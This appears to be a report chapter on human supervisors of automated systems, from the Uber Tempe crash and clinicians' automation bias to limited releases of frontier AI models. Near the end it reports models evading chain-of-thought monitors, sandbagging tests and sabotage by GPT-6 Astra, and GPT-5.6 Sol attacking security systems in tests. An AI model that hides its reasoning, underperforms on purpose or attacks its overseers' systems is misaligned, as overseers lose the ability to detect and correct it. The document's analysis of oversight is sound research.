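| Supervisor | What they see | Time to act | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver or pilot | The road or sky, and the vehicle's displays | Seconds | Take the controls |
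| Remote operator | Camera images sent over a network | Seconds to minutes | Advise the software or, at some companies, drive |
| Clinician reviewing outputs | The recommendation and the information behind it | Minutes, or days if the review comes afterwards | Reject or change the recommendation |
| Engineer on call | Alerts, logs and sometimes the model's written reasoning | Minutes to hours | Pause a run or cut its connections |
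| Outside evaluator | Whatever records the developer shares | Days to weeks | Report, and occasionally block the next stage |

Driving a car remotely is hard because the video arrives late and shows only part of the scene. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin, Texas, that happened while Tesla's remote staff were driving. In one, the safety monitor in the car asked for help, and the remote operator sped up, drove onto the kerb and hit a metal fence. At other companies, remote staff usually advise the software rather than drive the car.

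A clinician has more time but often depends on the program for the facts. An engineer on call may misread an alert even with hours available and full access to the logs, as OpenAI's staff did in June. An independent system steadies the X-62A before its safety pilots take over, but the safety driver in Uber's 2018 crash had no such help.

### The death in Tempe

The most detailed account of a supervisor's failure is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the death of Elaine Herzberg. The Uber test car was driving itself at 45 mph at night. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact as she pushed a bicycle across the road, but the software labelled her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each new label it discarded her earlier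 positions, so it never correctly predicted her path.

The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the safety driver take over. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, because the two systems' radars might interfere. The car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop, so the safety driver had to notice the danger before the software detected it.

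The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. But the safety driver's phone was streaming a television show, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel more than 500 metres. She looked up about one second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

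On paper she was well qualified. Uber's training lasted at least three weeks and included a closed course with motorised dummies as pedestrians. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, had never received a reprimand, and had won a performance award a few months earlier. The award was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, and did not assess whether drivers watched the road.

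Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Uber's competitor Cruise used two (Fortune, 2019). Each Uber car had a camera pointed at the driver, but managers rarely looked at the footage unless somebody reported a problem. They still found 18 drivers breaking the rule on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and the true number was probably higher because they checked so little.

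The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing one. The finding about oversight is more useful to other developers, because they can't rely on hiring supervisors who never get bored.

### Why attention fades

People are bad at watching for rare events. In a 1940s experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Researchers use the term "automation complacency" for monitoring a usually reliable automated system less closely than it needs. The NTSB cites evidence of it from air traffic control, simulated industrial plants, aircraft crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

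People also detect failures less reliably when a system seldom fails. A safety driver who covers 80 miles a day has to step in about eight times a day if the car makes a dangerous mistake every ten miles, but only once every 125 working days, on average, if it makes one every 10,000 miles. Supervision can therefore get worse as the system improves, and the developer may not notice, because a long period without interventions looks like success.

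### Reviewers who see the answer first

A doctor who checks a program's recommendations at least has to look at each case. But the recommendation can change how the doctor reads the case. This problem is called automation bias, in which people adopt a machine's advice without checking it independently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey traced both automation bias and complacency to how people divide their attention.

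Some of the largest effects come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that the researchers had invented but attributed to a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced from 82% to 46%. Because the researchers chose how many ratings would be wrong, the study doesn't show how often doctors would make such mistakes with a real product.

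Studies with language models have found smaller but still worrying effects. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, after adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants looked at the suggestions.

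Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 doctors questions about skin conditions. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The system helped them correct 110 wrong answers but led them to abandon 23 right ones.

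Doctors caught the system's errors more often when they thought its cited sources didn't support its answer. In 48 cases, a doctor's first answer was right and the system's was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the system, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the convincing sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. The results still suggest that a supervisor who checks for a citation, but not whether it settles the question, will approve some of the most persuasive mistakes.

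Explaining an AI system's recommendations does not reliably help supervisors catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect.

Other results look more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists adopted the wrong prediction in 12 of them. That is 0.2% of all observations, but 10% of the wrong predictions. The 0.2% matters to patients, but someone choosing supervisors should look at the 10%, because it measures how well people catch errors when they occur.

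In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) and corrected a wrong one in 29. Time pressure didn't make these errors more common, but it seemed to make them larger. If a hospital gives reviewers a longer queue, their errors may therefore get worse even if they agree with the program as often as before.

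Evidence from working clinics is thinner. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't, and found no systematic difference. This is evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught its mistakes.

### Choosing and training supervisors

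The evidence supports choosing supervisors who know the field well. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI advice more often, and that people defer more when advice is harder to check. A doctor who regularly manages blood thinners is therefore a better reviewer of a program that renews prescriptions for them than a doctor who would have to look up each drug interaction.

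Supervisors also need to know how the particular system fails. An excellent radiologist may not realise that a program performs poorly on images from one make of scanner. In Tempe, the software could not predict that a pedestrian would cross the road outside a marked crossing, although Uber's drivers said they routinely saw people do so. A driver who keeps both facts in mind has a specific reason to watch the side of the road. The developer should update its list of the system's known weaknesses whenever it changes the system, since an old list can make supervisors look in the wrong place.

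Training on staged failures gives people practice at recognising a problem and taking over, but it can't guarantee that they will be paying attention months later. Uber's training with dummies did not prevent the crash. The doctors in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and planted errors still misled them. Both groups in that trial had the same training, so the result shows only that the training wasn't enough, not that it was useless.

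Supervisors should not be the people who decide when to launch or expand. Someone who has promised a launch date has a reason to see an ambiguous failure as minor. At Uber, the head of operations was also the safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The company described its move from two people per car to one as an operational decision. An independent safety manager might have asked what the second person had been preventing.

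Finally, supervisors need the authority to stop the system without asking permission. A safety driver with two seconds to react has no time to ask, and an engineer with two hours may have to ask a manager who is asleep or reluctant to lose a week of work. Supervisors also need rules for when to stop the system and an assurance that a false alarm won't count against them.

### When good supervision hides faults

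Active supervisors can distort a trial in the opposite way, by hiding faults that appear only after they leave. This makes results such as those from Tesla's robotaxi service hard to interpret. The service began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with about a dozen cars and a safety monitor in each. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek described the monitor as having a finger on a kill switch.

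Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) counted Tesla's crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. Fortune (2026) cited Electrek's estimate that these crashes amounted to one every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers. The comparison is rough because the reports include incidents that a human driver might never report, such as a car backing into a pole or tree at 1 mph.

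A more basic difficulty is that the public had no data on how often the monitors prevented a crash. The crash reports are consistent with the cars alone crashing about once every 57,000 miles, if the monitors prevented no crashes, or about once every 14,000 miles, if they prevented three for each one that happened.

A developer can reduce this uncertainty by logging every intervention and simulating what the car would have done without it. If a monitor intervenes 50 times and the simulation predicts a crash in ten of those cases, the developer should add ten to its crash count when it estimates how the cars would do alone. The result is an estimate, because the simulation relies on assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted, but it is better than assuming that none of the 50 would have ended in a crash.

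Supervisors can instead let a fault develop before intervening. Javier Medrano, a former Tesla manager, alleges in a lawsuit that the company trained the drivers of its test cars to wait until the last possible moment to intervene so that it could gather data, according to SlashGear's *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit*. Waiting would reveal more about the software, but it would use up the few seconds available to protect other road users. The same experiment would be reasonable on a closed course with dummies.

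Tesla has since withdrawn many of its monitors. In January 2026 it began operating some robotaxis with nobody from the company inside, although *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’* (Hurd, 2026) reported that staff followed them in other cars. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) covered the company's announcement in July. Tesla decides which incidents count as "notable".

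By November, the regulator had 43 robotaxi crash reports on file, up from 22 in July, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. Tesla reported no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October. The median speed before a crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. So far, withdrawing the monitors has not exposed many serious faults. However, the cars stay off highways and mostly drive slowly, and the 3.11 million miles exclude miles driven with a monitor on board. At least one car still had a monitor in August, when it drove into a large, water-filled pothole.

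The pseudonymous critic Motorhead (2026) argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that robotaxi crashes are rising faster than miles. Tesla's driverless miles, though, appear to have grown about eightfold between July and mid-October, while crash reports roughly doubled by November. The reports also include cars with monitors, whose miles are missing from Tesla's total, so neither Motorhead's comparison nor this one is sound. Motorhead also counts five interventions by remote operators. A car with no one in it may still have a supervisor, and a fair test of the software alone would have to count that person's help.

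### Keeping supervisors alert

Shorter shifts are the simplest countermeasure. Uber had allowed up to ten hours of driving a shift, and after the crash it cut time in the driver's seat to four. This should reduce fatigue, but the Tempe car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes when it crashed, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor. Mackworth's results suggest that people who are only monitoring should swap roles about every half hour. In a two-person car, the driver and the note-taker could swap at each planned stop.

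A second person can spot a hazard that the driver has missed and discourages the driver from watching television. The NTSB concluded that taking away the second person had removed a layer of protection, and Uber went back to two operators when it resumed testing in December 2018. Among reviewers, the doctors in the skin study gave up a right answer about 35% of the time when the AI was wrong. Two such doctors would both do so only about 12% of the time if they erred independently, but they would see the same convincing citation, so their errors would probably coincide. A second reviewer adds more by judging the case before seeing either the program's answer or the first reviewer's.

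Cameras can now monitor attention in real time. Uber installed a system that alerts the driver and reports to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It would almost certainly have reacted to a 26.5-second glance. But it detects where the driver is looking, not whether they are thinking about the road. The NTSB said only that adding this system and the second operator "begins to address" the oversight problem. Uber had also cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph and restricted testing to a one-mile loop, so the effect of the cameras can't be isolated from its later record.

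Supervisors also need time to act on the reports. Medrano alleges in his lawsuit that he oversaw 38 test drivers when Tesla's own limit was 15 per manager, and that he once took a call about a crash in his sleep. Uber's centre in Tempe had 16 supervisors for 254 drivers, or about 16 drivers each, but the supervisors still rarely watched the footage. A reasonable ratio helps only if checking is a scheduled part of the job.

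Seeded errors, such as fake fraudulent requests that a shop adds to its refund queue, tackle complacency more directly. Airport security uses them too, adding fake images of weapons to real X-ray scans. People detect failures better when failures are common, so seeding should help keep reviewers looking. The medical trials show that seeded errors can measure how well people resist bad advice, but the trials weren't designed to test whether regular seeding makes people more vigilant.

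Seeding suits a queue of prescriptions, where the organisers can remove each planted error before it reaches a patient. Making a car swerve towards a cyclist to test the safety driver would be reckless. If a doctor catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, so a hospital needs several months of results before it judges any one reviewer. The planted errors should resemble the persuasive ones in the skin study, with a real source attached, because a reviewer who learns to spot only absurd doses will score well on the test but miss subtler errors in real prescriptions.

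### Can the developer's own experts be impartial?

Developers usually choose supervisors from their own staff, who know the system and can be present on every shift to take control if it fails. An outside expert who visits once a month can't do this. But employees may be punished for finding faults. Medrano alleges in a lawsuit that Tesla fired him for raising safety concerns. Even the fear of such treatment could make a supervisor hesitate to report a near miss.

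Pressure can also be subtle. A doctor whom a company pays to review its program may sincerely come to share the company's view of which disagreements are minor. In Utah, doctors working for Doctronic agreed with about nine in ten of its program's recommendations to renew a prescription. This might reflect good recommendations, lenient reviewers or both. The best way to find out is to have doctors with no tie to the company assess a sample of the same patients without seeing the program's answers, then compare their decisions with those of the company's reviewers. If the two groups agree, the company's figure becomes much more credible.

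Outsiders can also question things that insiders have stopped noticing. After the Tempe crash, an external review that Uber commissioned recommended unannounced checks on safety drivers. The cars already had the cameras for such checks. Uber could have paid for this review before putting the cars on the road.

Evaluators from outside the company may not be independent or competent. An evaluator has some reason to soften its criticism if it accepts free access to a developer's models, as METR's reviewers did at OpenAI, or hopes to be invited back. AISI is a government body, yet it ran its own cybersecurity test without a live monitor.

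A developer can get most of the benefit by dividing the work between its own supervisors and an outside team. Its own supervisors handle anything that needs a response within minutes. The outside team picks which records to examine, sees them unedited, plants some of the errors and can delay the next stage. A regulator or licensing board should appoint that team, as Utah's did when it chose the doctor who oversees reviews of Nolla's acne prescriptions. The developer can still pay for the team, as long as it can't choose a more agreeable one next time.

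## Release of frontier models to selected users

The developer of a frontier model can also limit an early release by choosing who uses it. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that continued any text a user gave it. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it released only the smallest of four versions. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In the meantime, it gave selected researchers early access to the biggest versions. In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and that readers found the full model's writing only slightly more credible than the next-largest version's. The staged release gave researchers nine months to study GPT-2 before the public could download OpenAI's full model. But two Brown University graduates had already published their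 own copy of it in August, and holding a model back achieves little once someone else has built an equivalent. OpenAI also could not take back any version it had released, whereas in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept the weights of their best models to themselves and could still withdraw access.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview first to its own staff and then to selected partners. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, according to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's computer systems, so before letting staff use it widely, the company spent 24 hours reviewing its alignment, meaning how far it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic had never held such a review before internal use. The model passed, and staff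 began using an early version on 24 February.

A one-day review can catch only behaviour that shows up quickly. The next six weeks of internal use, before Anthropic published the card on 7 April, were more informative. Anthropic found problems in its own safety processes and reported a few "problematic actions" by early internal versions of the model. It collected reports from staff and ran automated checks on records of the model's work. It concluded that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far, but that the model's rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because it was so capable.

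Staff also learned that the model could, without help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Largely for this reason, Anthropic decided against a general release. Instead, it gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, for use only in cybersecurity, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that 40 companies received it, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. By late April, Mozilla had used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

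Anthropic states in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require this restriction. Under the policy, it had assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and judged that catastrophic risks remained low. These assessments did not cover breaking into computers. Because the restriction was voluntary, no rule determined when it should be lifted, and Anthropic was free to drop it.

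In June, Anthropic publicly released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it presented as a safer version of Mythos, but took both offline within days. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that the US government had ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using them. Selected customers have since used Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, so Anthropic still chooses who gets the most dangerous abilities even when it offers a model more widely.

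### Unauthorised access through a vendor

Releasing a model only to selected users isolates it only if nobody else gains access. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private online chat group reportedly gained access to it. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, writes that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group kept using the model, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's computing environment.

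David Lindner, the chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. For example, if 2,000 people can use a model and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Lindner also said that China must already have gained access, which is speculation.

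A developer can limit how many people have access to a model, but it also has to check who is using it. If the report is right, the intruders kept using Mythos Preview for two weeks, although the release's main protection was a limit on who had access. The developer also has to count contractors among the people with access, even if they only help run the systems.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, of which Sol is the most capable. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that in June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners while the administration built a way to test new models. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI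 supplied names and the government gave feedback on them. The first list had about 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name publicly.

These customers could use the models for ordinary work through OpenAI's programming tool Codex or by connecting their own software. Approved organisations could also get versions with relaxed safeguards, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it hoped to learn whether its safeguards would stop misuse and still let legitimate users do their work. While the model writes an answer, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) checks the answer for signs of misuse in cybersecurity or biology. If it finds any, the system may pause while a larger model reads the whole conversation and decides whether to withhold the answer. These checks could block legitimate work because a security engineer testing her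 own company's login page, for example, can look much like an attacker.

A limited trial is a good way to learn how much trouble a model's safety checks cause legitimate users, because that depends on what people ordinarily ask. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and the checks wrongly flag 1% of the others. They will then flag about 100 legitimate requests for every malicious one. Testers who write attacks all day can measure how many attacks get through, but they can't measure how much trouble these false alarms cause.

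OpenAI planned to open the models to everyone within weeks, and had outside experts keep trying to break the safeguards during the preview. It did not announce what result would end the preview. By early September, Sol was the top model in ChatGPT's ordinary chat window. The false alarms were harder to get rid of. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that frontier models in general were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version for vetted defenders, and set up two levels of access for them in its Daybreak programme (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

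### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI mostly checked GPT-6 Astra before launching it to any customers. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. By then, OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release by several weeks.

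OpenAI began launching GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few other companies, including the design software company Canva, had tried the model earlier, according to Mitchell's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra for paid ChatGPT users* (2026). Notebookcheck reports that Astra reached subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan, a day after the launch, though only for long tasks and programming. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, with vetted defenders to get access later.

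The case for the wider release rested on earlier tests, since no one could have learned much from a single day of use. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, OpenAI gave the models the hardest tasks from the test in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and added security systems as tempting targets. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while Astra did so in none.

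OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a few approved customers for longer than Astra, even though Astra reached the Critical level and Sol did not. The likely reasons are OpenAI's stronger safeguards for Astra and the government's request in June. A company's own danger levels therefore do not reliably predict how long it will limit a release.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and released it first to vetted organisations in its Fairwind Program. These organisations could give access only to approved teams and could not resell or share it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) describes their access as free of guardrails. Google also took part in the US government's voluntary process for early access to powerful models.

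BOL News reports in *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* that Google planned to use early testers' feedback to strengthen Argon's safeguards before widening access, but at first gave no date for the wider release. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced that release in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 13 October. Developers, businesses and paying subscribers then got access, while free users still had to wait.

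Many of the results Google presented with the wider release concerned usefulness. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that Argon had helped Google's engineers submit over 35% more code changes with AI agents and undo nearly a third fewer changes. The drop in undone changes is some evidence of reliability, but a company has to count the cases where a model oversteps its instructions to know whether it does so. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published the same day, covers Google's approach to safety and security.

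| Model | Who chose the users | What they could do | Length of the limited stage | Basis for wider access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Cybersecurity only | No general release of this version | Anthropic used its findings to plan later models |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, with government approval | Ordinary work | Several weeks planned | Users' feedback and further testing |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Ordinary work; advanced hacking only for a few testers | About a day before paid subscribers got access | Tests finished before launch |
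| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Mainly cyber defence | 13 days | Early testers' feedback on safeguards |

### Keeping out misusers and learning about the model

A developer may release a model only to selected users, either to keep a known ability away from people who would misuse it or to learn how the model behaves before many people depend on it. Companies often call both "phased release", but the two aims call for different users, safeguards and ways of ending the restriction.

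If a developer wants to keep criminals from using a model that can write software to break into other people's computers, the ideal users are a few hundred trustworthy security engineers. They may need a version that refuses fewer requests, because their job involves finding holes. The developer doesn't have to discover anything new about the model to begin or end this restriction. It can lift the restriction once the engineers have fixed the worst flaws, once the safeguards for the public version hold up under attack, or once criminals can get an equally good model elsewhere.

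Engineers alone are a poor choice of users for a trial meant to reveal unknown behaviour, because they bring only one kind of work. The developer should instead include accountants, teachers and programmers in several countries, and give them all the version it plans to sell. It should watch what the model does for them and widen access only when the results meet its exit criteria.

OpenAI drew a related distinction when it prepared Astra. Its safeguards had to stop malicious people from using the model for attacks and contain harmful actions that the model took without being asked. Vetting customers helps only with the first danger, since a model can overstep an honest user's instructions.

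By this standard, the clearest trial was Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the model beforehand, monitored it while staff used it for real work, and published problems it found. But an AI company's staff are unusual users, and a capable model can do serious damage on the systems where its developer builds other models. Internal use therefore needs its own entry criteria. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar rule, under which an Astra-class model must pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's staff can use it.

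Project Glasswing mainly served to keep a known ability from people who would misuse it. Anthropic also intended to apply what it learned to the release of later models, but partners could use the model only for security, so their work would show little about how it behaved in other uses.

The GPT-5.6 preview was a trial in a narrower sense. OpenAI sensibly checked real use for a kind of problem it already knew to look for, safeguards that interrupt honest work. The preview could also have revealed other faults by accident. Argon's 13 days with vetted defenders could have served both to test for known problems and to find unexpected ones, since Google collected feedback and monitored the model for signs that it was going beyond its instructions. But two weeks is too short to show harms that build up slowly, such as staff losing the habit of checking the model's work.

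Even a small preview can produce a lot of data. If 100 people at each of 20 companies give a new model ten tasks a day, it receives 200,000 tasks in ten working days. The first search of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests found unauthorised access in about one run in 23,500. At that rate, it would occur eight or nine times during the preview, though someone would still have to notice it.

OpenAI has tried to deal with this by monitoring Astra after the wider release as well. A system of classifiers checks the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools for a customer, and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. General release therefore continues to provide evidence, but it also exposes far more people while that evidence comes in. OpenAI also found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there,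 which weakens the method. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it was able to do badly on tests on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI stresses that it had asked the model to hide in most of these cases. The results still mean that the absence of an alert is weaker evidence of good behaviour for Astra than it was for Sol.

At the launch, OpenAI also published results from a simulation based on more than 54,000 programming tasks from inside the company. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. Real tasks are better evidence than invented ones, but these came from OpenAI's own staff, and the flags would miss any misbehaviour that was not visible to the monitor.

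### Advantages for the chosen firms

Selected release gives some companies a better tool than their rivals have, though how much this matters depends on the terms. A Glasswing partner could fix its software sooner than a competitor, but it was not allowed to use Mythos Preview to write a new product. Customers in the GPT-5.6 preview could use the strongest model on the market for any work they liked. OpenAI complained that the government's process kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad who needed them.

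The developers argue that early access for defenders also protects everyone else. This is convincing for widely used software. When Mozilla fixes 271 flaws in Firefox, anyone who installs the update benefits, even without access to Mythos. The argument is less convincing for a small hospital that runs its own booking system, because no Glasswing partner will fix that system. Lindner expects smaller companies to have particular trouble keeping up with attacks that use AI.

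The newer programmes reach beyond technology companies. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services among the defenders the company wants to help first. But Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the group as Google Cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners, so a hospital may have a better chance of getting access if it is already a Google Cloud customer. A developer could address this by publishing its criteria, taking applications from any organisation that meets them, and reserving some places for small organisations.

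### Government approval of customers

Critics of the GPT-5.6 preview objected more to the government's role than to the delay. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the country had had an "informal" licensing system without consistent rules since Mythos. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab also saw a "backdoor licensing regime". Roytburg and Nolan report a further concern that officials could favour some companies over others, because the government publishes no criteria and rejected companies cannot appeal.

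A person familiar with the decision told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities, not because it was becoming stricter in general. On this account, officials wanted to be sure that the company had adequate safeguards. That is a legitimate aim, and officials may know about threats that a company doesn't. But it justifies checking the safeguards, and doesn't explain why officials should comment on a customer list without saying what would disqualify a customer.

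OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step while the administration developed the process that an executive order had called for earlier that month, but said it did not want such approval to become the long-term default. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, though it had good reason to agree because it had just seen Anthropic take two models offline.

The government's action against Anthropic also drew criticism from security experts. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. He found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. If he is right, the order took Fable away from customers but did little to hinder attackers. The case for restricting a model depends on what people can get elsewhere, as OpenAI found with GPT-2.

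### Unusual users and claims that are hard to check

The users a developer trusts differ from the public. A security engineer is less likely than a lonely teenager to ask a model for comfort, or to believe a confident but false answer about a drug. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic put its tests of ordinary conversation, including those on self-harm and child safety, in an appendix because so few people would use the model. This was reasonable for Glasswing, but Anthropic could learn little from the partners' experience about such risks in a model released to the public.

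A trial in which early users get a model with relaxed safeguards can't show how often the public version will refuse honest requests or how easily people will get around its limits. To learn both, a developer needs a separate group using the version with standard safeguards. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 allowed for this because customers could use the model with those safeguards in place.

Outsiders also have trouble judging whether a model is as dangerous as its developer claims. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". The suspicion is fair in principle, because a company flatters its own product by calling it "too dangerous to release", and few people could try the model. Anthropic answered with a system card of more than 240 pages and tests by outside groups, including government organisations.

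Later evidence supports the claim about hacking ability. Mozilla reported 271 flaws in its own browser and had no obvious reason to invent them. In June OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, and it later restricted Astra's hacking abilities for much the same reason Anthropic had given for Mythos. Outsiders will find it harder to check whether the restrictions reduced the number of attacks, or whether selected customers saw misbehaviour that nobody published. Developers could make the second question easier to answer by publishing, at the end of each preview, how many people took part, how many tasks they ran and how many incidents they reported.

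## What a trial without accidents shows

An agent that gets one refund in ten wrong still has about a 12% chance of paying 20 refunds in a row correctly, but less than a one-in-a-billion chance of paying 200. A trial without accidents is therefore stronger evidence of a low failure rate when the system has been used more times. From the number of uses, a developer can calculate how high the failure rate could still be.

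### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of its uses, and the uses are independent, meaning that one result doesn't change the chance of the next. The system gets through a single use with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* uses in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with *n* clean uses, set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

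(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for more than about 30 uses the upper limit is close to 3/*n*. After 300 uses without an accident, it is about 1%. The figure of 59 fraudulent requests that a shop might plant to test its checks comes from the same formula, since 3/59 is about 5%.

95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were 1% or more, fewer than 5% of trials with 300 uses would have no failures. The chance that the rate is below 1% may not be 95%, because it also depends on what people knew about the system before the trial.

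In Utah, 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs must now be reviewed before the renewal program can gain more authority over that group. Even if none of the 250 were harmful, the true rate of harmful renewals could still be as high as 1.2%.

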